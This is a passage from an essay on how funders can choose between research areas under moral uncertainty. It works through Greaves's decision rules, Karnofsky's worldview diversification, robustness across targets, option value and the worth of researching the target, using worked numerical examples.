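Greaves compares three rules for this situation. The liberal rule permits any option unless some other option beats it at every credence in the range, so it permits both A and B. The restrictive rule forbids an option if anything beats it at even one credence, so it forbids both, and the chooser can't avoid doing wrong. Under the third rule, an option is definitely permitted if it is best throughout the range and definitely forbidden if some other option beats it at every credence. Otherwise, as with A and B, there is no fact about whether it is permitted. Greaves's draft words the condition for definite permission more loosely, but her discussion only makes sense with this version.

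Greaves finds the liberal rule too shallow. Under that rule, the chooser is like the donkey between two identical bales of hay and should simply pick one, but people who face complex cluelessness feel much more uneasy than this comparison suggests. One reply is that a little extra hay would settle the donkey's choice, whereas an extra 0.5 for B would leave both areas unbeaten. If the unease is rational at all, Greaves prefers the third rule, which may describe the predicament better but gives the chooser no more help than the liberal rule.

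Another objection is that the liberal rule permits a series of switches that ends in a loss. Suppose someone plans to fund A, switches to B, and then switches to a version of A that does 0.5 less good. The rule permits each switch, but the final plan is worse than the original at every credence. DiGiovanni replies that this argument assumes each choice must ignore the options a person has already given up. Someone who remembers giving up the better version of A can refuse the last switch.

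The rule can also permit an option that is never the best. An area worth 5.1 under both targets loses to A or B at every credence in the table, but neither A nor B beats it across the whole range. Amending the rule to exclude options that aren't best at any credence solves this.

The most serious objection is that if unawareness makes the ranges very wide, almost no option is beaten, so the rule gives no guidance. Defenders can reply that admitting this is honest, and that a person can use other reasons to choose among the permitted options. A funder could, for example, pick the area where its staff are best at judging grants.

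### Dividing resources between worldviews

*Worldview Diversification* (Holden Karnofsky, 2016) explains why the funder now called Coefficient Giving didn't put all its money behind its best guess. Karnofsky defines a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. He estimates that if a year of a chicken's life matters as much as a year of a person's, campaigns against cages do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the best global health charity. The campaigns do no good if chickens don't matter morally.

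Someone who maximises expected value could give everything to helping chickens because of a small chance that they matter. Karnofsky would rather put substantial resources behind every worldview he finds highly plausible, when the funder is deeply uncertain between them and each has steeply diminishing returns. He guesses that in some causes ten times as much money would do only twice as much good. Suppose this is true of ten worldviews, and that a tenth of the money would do 5 units of good in the best one and 1 unit in each of the others. Giving everything to the best one would do 10 units of good, while an even split would do 14. Giving everything to the best one would do more good than an even split only if a tenth of the money did more than nine times as much good there as in each of the others.

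In the example with two targets, suppose half the grant does 70% as much good as the whole. Splitting it equally between A and B achieves 9.8 if target 1 is right and 5.6 if target 2 is. The split has an expected value of 6.9 at a credence of 0.3 in target 1 and 8.5 at 0.7, and it beats giving everything to either area at every credence in between. Diminishing returns can therefore produce a clear answer where the liberal rule alone couldn't. If returns were constant, the split would have an expected value of only 5.5 at even credence, less than the 6 from A. Karnofsky doesn't recommend that people who give $100 or even $100,000 a year diversify, because sums that small hardly affect the returns.

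He also gives a reason that doesn't require adding up value across worldviews. Suppose ten people with different values know that one of them will get all the money, but not which one. If they agree to share it equally, the lucky person loses half of what they could have achieved and the other nine gain a great deal. If Karnofsky's guess about returns is right, each of them can expect to achieve five times as much by agreeing to share as by keeping whatever they get.

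Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, objects to giving each cause a fixed budget. Suppose an extra $1 million would buy 10 units of progress on target 1 or 3 units on target 2 in the first year, and 4 units on target 1 or 9 on target 2 in the second (the numbers are invented). If target 2's budget lends $1 million to target 1's in the first year and gets it back in the second, each target gains 6 units overall. Fixed budgets miss that gain. They also imply that the value of progress on one target relative to the other changes from year to year.

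Richard Ngo replied in the comments that a worldview could borrow from its own budget in other years, and that trade between worldviews is good too. But he warned that people whose worldview centers on AI risk might grow more alarmed every year and keep borrowing. Separate budgets exist partly to protect the other worldviews if one is badly wrong, and a cap on loans would keep most of that protection. Sempere dislikes trade because the terms would depend on which side bargains harder. He would prefer to estimate the relative value of the causes, but admits that nobody can yet do this well.

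### Work that is useful under many targets

Another strategy is to choose an area whose value doesn't depend on which target is right. Suppose area C is worth 5.5 under either target. C beats B at every credence from 0.3 to 0.7, so the liberal rule no longer permits B. It still permits A, which does better than C above a credence of about 0.44, so the choice between A and C remains open. At even credence, choosing C over A gives up half a unit of value in exchange for not depending on the target.

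Interpretability is plausibly useful under many targets, since understanding a model could help to prevent accidents, takeovers and deliberate cruelty. But an area can seem this useful simply because people have thought of many benefits. For DiGiovanni, a robust project must aim at an outcome that is really good and must bring it about without side effects that outweigh it. He warns that people often check one condition and forget the other. Interpretability might help under every target on the list but also make AI more capable, which could do harm under several of them.

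A funder can also wait to learn the true target and then choose the better area. With equal credence in the two targets, the grant is then worth $0.5\times10+0.5\times6=8$. If the delay reduces the grant's effect by a quarter, waiting is no better than funding A now. If the funder has only an even chance of ever learning the target, a loss of one seventh is enough to remove the advantage. Waiting is therefore a poor choice for work on dangers that may arrive within a few years.

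Building something can also preserve options. Karnofsky values having staff who can work on many causes, because the organisation can then expand quickly if its views change. In AI safety, methods that keep powerful systems open to correction would let people change the goal later.

DiGiovanni doubts that leaving decisions to the future avoids the problem, because nobody can predict well enough what the people who inherit the money or power will do with it. A correctable AI system, for instance, serves whoever can correct it. The best reply is that some options are much easier to reverse than others. A funder can still give a reserve fund to A or B next year, but nobody can remove a value built permanently into every powerful AI system. This is a good reason for a funder with plausible successors to keep some money back, but a weaker reason to favour a whole research area for its option value,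 since the researchers' results will be available to everyone.

### When the targets have no common scale

All these calculations assume that a unit of good under target 1 is worth the same as a unit under target 2. If a unit under target 2 is worth more than 1.5 units under target 1, B beats A when the chooser gives both targets equal credence. The chooser may have no way to work out how much a unit under one target is worth in units of the other, because the two moral views give different accounts of what value is.

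In a later account of how it divides its money, Open Philanthropy describes how this can go wrong. Suppose helping a chicken is equally likely to be worth 1% as much as helping a person or nothing at all. If we hold the value of helping a person fixed, helping a chicken is worth 0.5% as much on average, so helping 300,000 chickens is better than helping 1,000 people. If we instead hold the value of helping a chicken fixed, helping a person is worth either 100 times as much or astronomically more, so the average is astronomical and helping the 1,000 people is better. Both calculations use the same beliefs. Open Philanthropy finds the first more intuitive but knows of no principle that justifies preferring it.

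Without an exchange rate, the expected values of 6 and 5 are meaningless, and so is the 8 from learning the target first. An area that does more good than another under every target is still better, whatever the units. Neither A nor B does more good under every target, so a rule that permits unbeaten options still permits both.

Dividing the grant still makes some sense, because the chooser can compare each result with the best available under the same target. With the diminishing returns assumed earlier, the equal split achieves 98% of the best result under target 1 and 93% under target 2, while giving everything to A achieves 100% and 33%. But the chooser still has to decide what share each target gets, and treating a percentage point as equal under both targets would bring back an exchange rate. Ngo compares the problem to voting, which people use when they can't measure how much each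 voter cares. A vote produces a decision, but it doesn't show that the decision did the most good.

### Research on the target itself

If a funder considers the possible targets equally likely, learning the true one before choosing raises the expected value from 6 to 8. A certain answer is therefore worth up to 2 units, or up to 100 if 50 similar grants depend on it.

The case for learning the target first doesn't depend on a precise credence. At every credence from 0.3 to 0.7, learning the target first beats A by at least 1.2 units and B by at least 1.8. So even the liberal rule requires the study if it is certain to give the right answer and doing it reduces the total by less than 1.2 units. If doing it reduced the total by nothing, the case wouldn't depend on a common scale either, because learning the target first would do at least as well as A and B under each target.

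Research on moral questions never gives a certain answer. If a study identifies the right target 70% of the time, a chooser who starts from even credence would fund A when the study raises the credence in target 1 to 0.7, and B when it lowers it to 0.3. The average value is then 6.5 units, only half a unit more than without the study. A study with 60% accuracy is worth nothing, because a result in favour of target 2 lowers the credence only to 0.4, where the two areas are equal. Two independent studies of that accuracy are worth about 0.24 units together, because they can lower the credence to 0.31 if both favour target 2, but a funder who judged each study on its own would never pay for the first.

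Open Philanthropy took the case seriously enough to say that it might fund research on the merits of different worldviews. Its *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* made it a major priority to examine the contestable views behind its choice of causes and invite debate on them. Its earlier report on which animals matter morally is less encouraging, because when it was finished, its author still wasn't comfortable publishing even rough guesses at how much each species counts.

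Questions about how research affects a known target may be easier to make progress on. Cotton-Barratt thought the estimates in his comparison of early and late AI might be easy to improve, because hardly anyone had studied them. DiGiovanni suggests testing forecasting methods in fields where people have often discovered considerations that completely changed their conclusions, to see which methods remain reliable. Such a test could show how much to trust forecasts about a world with advanced AI, but not whether survival matters more than suffering.

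The argument against researching the target is that the research may never end. A philosopher who works out how to compare happiness with suffering will still need to know which beings can suffer, and then how to act when experts disagree about that. Karnofsky lists uncertainty about how to handle uncertainty among his own difficulties. Each study can lead to another, and dangerous AI may arrive before anyone has funded A or B.

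A funder can deal with this by setting a limit in advance. Before paying for a study, the funder can ask which results would change the grant, how likely they are, and whether they would come in time. In the example, the study only has to show whether the credence in target 1 should be above or below 0.4, not which target is the true one. For many pairs of areas, the credence at which the ranking changes will be far from any the funder could reasonably hold, so the money should go straight to the better area.
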